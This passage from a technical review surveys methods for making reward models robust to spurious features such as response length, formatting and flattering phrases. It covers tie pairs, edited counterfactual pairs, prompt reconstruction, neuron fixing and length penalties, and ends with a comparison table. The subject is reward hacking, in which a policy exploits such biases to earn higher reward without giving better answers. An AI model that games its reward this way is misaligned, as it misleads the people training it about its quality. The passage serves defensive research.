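The ties work less well if the model can recognise them. If a reward model detects only the phrase "Yes, you are right.", adding one tie for every ordinary pair, with the phrase in one of the two responses, lowers the best reward gap g from 1.39 to 0.62, where σ(g) = (0.8 + 0.5)/2. But a model that can also tell whether a response fits its prompt can keep the gap of 1.39 on ordinary pairs and use a gap of zero on ties. RRM's other pairs train this ability. The ties also cannot remove features that depend on the prompt. For example, a response cannot flatter the opinion of a user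 who appears in a different prompt.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) proposes Crome, which uses a language model to write edited responses for training pairs. Some pairs differ in an attribute that should matter, and the better version is labelled as preferred. Others differ only in ways that should not matter, and are labelled as ties. The designer has to identify what makes an answer good, but does not have to list the biases.

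Edited pairs can enforce counterfactual invariance itself, not just the independence that follows from it. In the earlier tone example, both MMD penalties are zero although length changes every score. Labelling two versions of a response that differ only in length as a tie gives that reward model a loss of 1.13, compared with 0.69 for an invariant one. However, if the language model adds a fact or an error while lengthening an answer, the tie also trains the reward model to ignore that change.

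### Rewarding answers that fit the prompt

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to strengthen the wanted signal without specifying an unwanted one. They train a decoder to reconstruct an embedding of the prompt from the response, so the reconstruction error s should be low when the response addresses the prompt. They train on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, so that the decoder can pick up what the four share despite their differences in style.

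The error enters the preference loss as

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k(s(chosen) − s(rejected))),

where k is a weight. As the paper shows, the best reward under this loss is the ordinary reward minus k times the error. This exposes a limit of the method. If the ordinary reward contains a bonus of 1.39 for a phrase, the new reward contains it as well, unless the phrase happens to raise the reconstruction error by enough to cancel it.

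The decoder gave a lower error to the original than to a stylistic rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but it distinguished chosen from rejected responses only about 50% of the time. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the decoder adds information the labels lack. The 50% result is hard to reconcile with their argument that the term strengthens the effect of the prompt's intent, which assumes that chosen responses usually fit the prompt better. Even so, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, rose from 83.22% to 86.83%, a gain they attribute to their nine-billion-parameter model. Their theory assumes that style is independent of the prompt, which is false for length when some questions call for longer answers. The decoder can treat refusals of harmful requests as off-topic, so they switch the term off when the chosen response has a much higher error than the rejected one.

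### Correcting a finished reward model

A developer who cannot retrain the reward model can still adjust its output. The crudest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character or token. CIRM, a method by Shinoda and colleagues, instead changes the network's activations while it scores a response. It uses 500 benchmark examples to find neurons whose activations correlate with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. It then fixes each of these neurons at its median activation, so that differences in these features can no longer affect the score through those neurons.

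CIRM corrected the ranking in the example about autumn leaves. The correct answer scored −3.0625 and the false one −3.1250, but this gap corresponds to only a 51.6% chance of preferring the correct answer.

The method's effect on benchmarks depends on how much of the network it edits. In a reward model with two billion parameters, it fixed 1.7% of the neurons. Accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, and the share of preferred responses that were longer than the dispreferred ones fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. In a larger model, it fixed only 0.085% of the neurons. Accuracy on the hard part fell from 49.8% to 49.0%, and the share of longer preferred responses stayed at about 63%.

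A length penalty raised the larger model's accuracy on the hard part to 59.6%, but lowered it on the easy part from 88.4% to 82.4%. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM avoids this trade-off. For the larger model, it probably does so because it changed very little.

The results for policies are more encouraging. The researchers trained a Llama policy with DPO on data labelled by the smaller reward model. CIRM raised the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 47.5% to 50.1%, and its length-corrected win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. The length penalty gave a higher corrected rate, 44.5%, but lowered the uncorrected rate to 40.2%. CIRM's main limits are that neurons which track length may also carry information about quality, and that it misses features spread thinly over many neurons.

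### The methods side by side

| Method | Knowledge of Z required | Dependence removed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD penalty | A value or bin for every training response | Any difference between the score distributions, overall or within each label | Noisy with small bins; prompt offsets can hide a bias |
| Pearson penalty with a separate length layer (ODIN) | A number for every training response | Linear dependence, pooled over prompts | Misses other dependence and bias within prompts |
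| HSIC | A value for every training response, and a kernel on those values | Any dependence, without bins | Needs a second bandwidth; offsets can still hide a bias |
| Mutual-information penalty (DIR) | Which response in each pair has more of the feature | Any dependence within pairs that the classifier can read | Keeps part of a labeller bias; no effect if the chosen response always has the feature |
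| Split representation (CausalRM) | None | No specific dependence; compression discards what helps little in predicting labels | Cannot distinguish quality from a bias that predicts the labels |
| Re-paired data (RRM) | None | Dependence on features visible without the prompt | The model can learn to treat mismatched pairs differently |
| Edited data (Crome) | None, but a list of qualities that should count | Changes in score between edited versions | Edits may change quality as well |
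| Prompt reconstruction (Lu and colleagues) | None | None directly; adds a reward for fitting the prompt | Leaves existing bonuses in place |
| Fixed neurons (CIRM) | Values for a few hundred examples | Dependence that passes through the selected neurons | Little effect when it edits few neurons |
| Length penalty | The length of each response when scoring it | A constant bonus per token | Penalises long answers that deserve their score |
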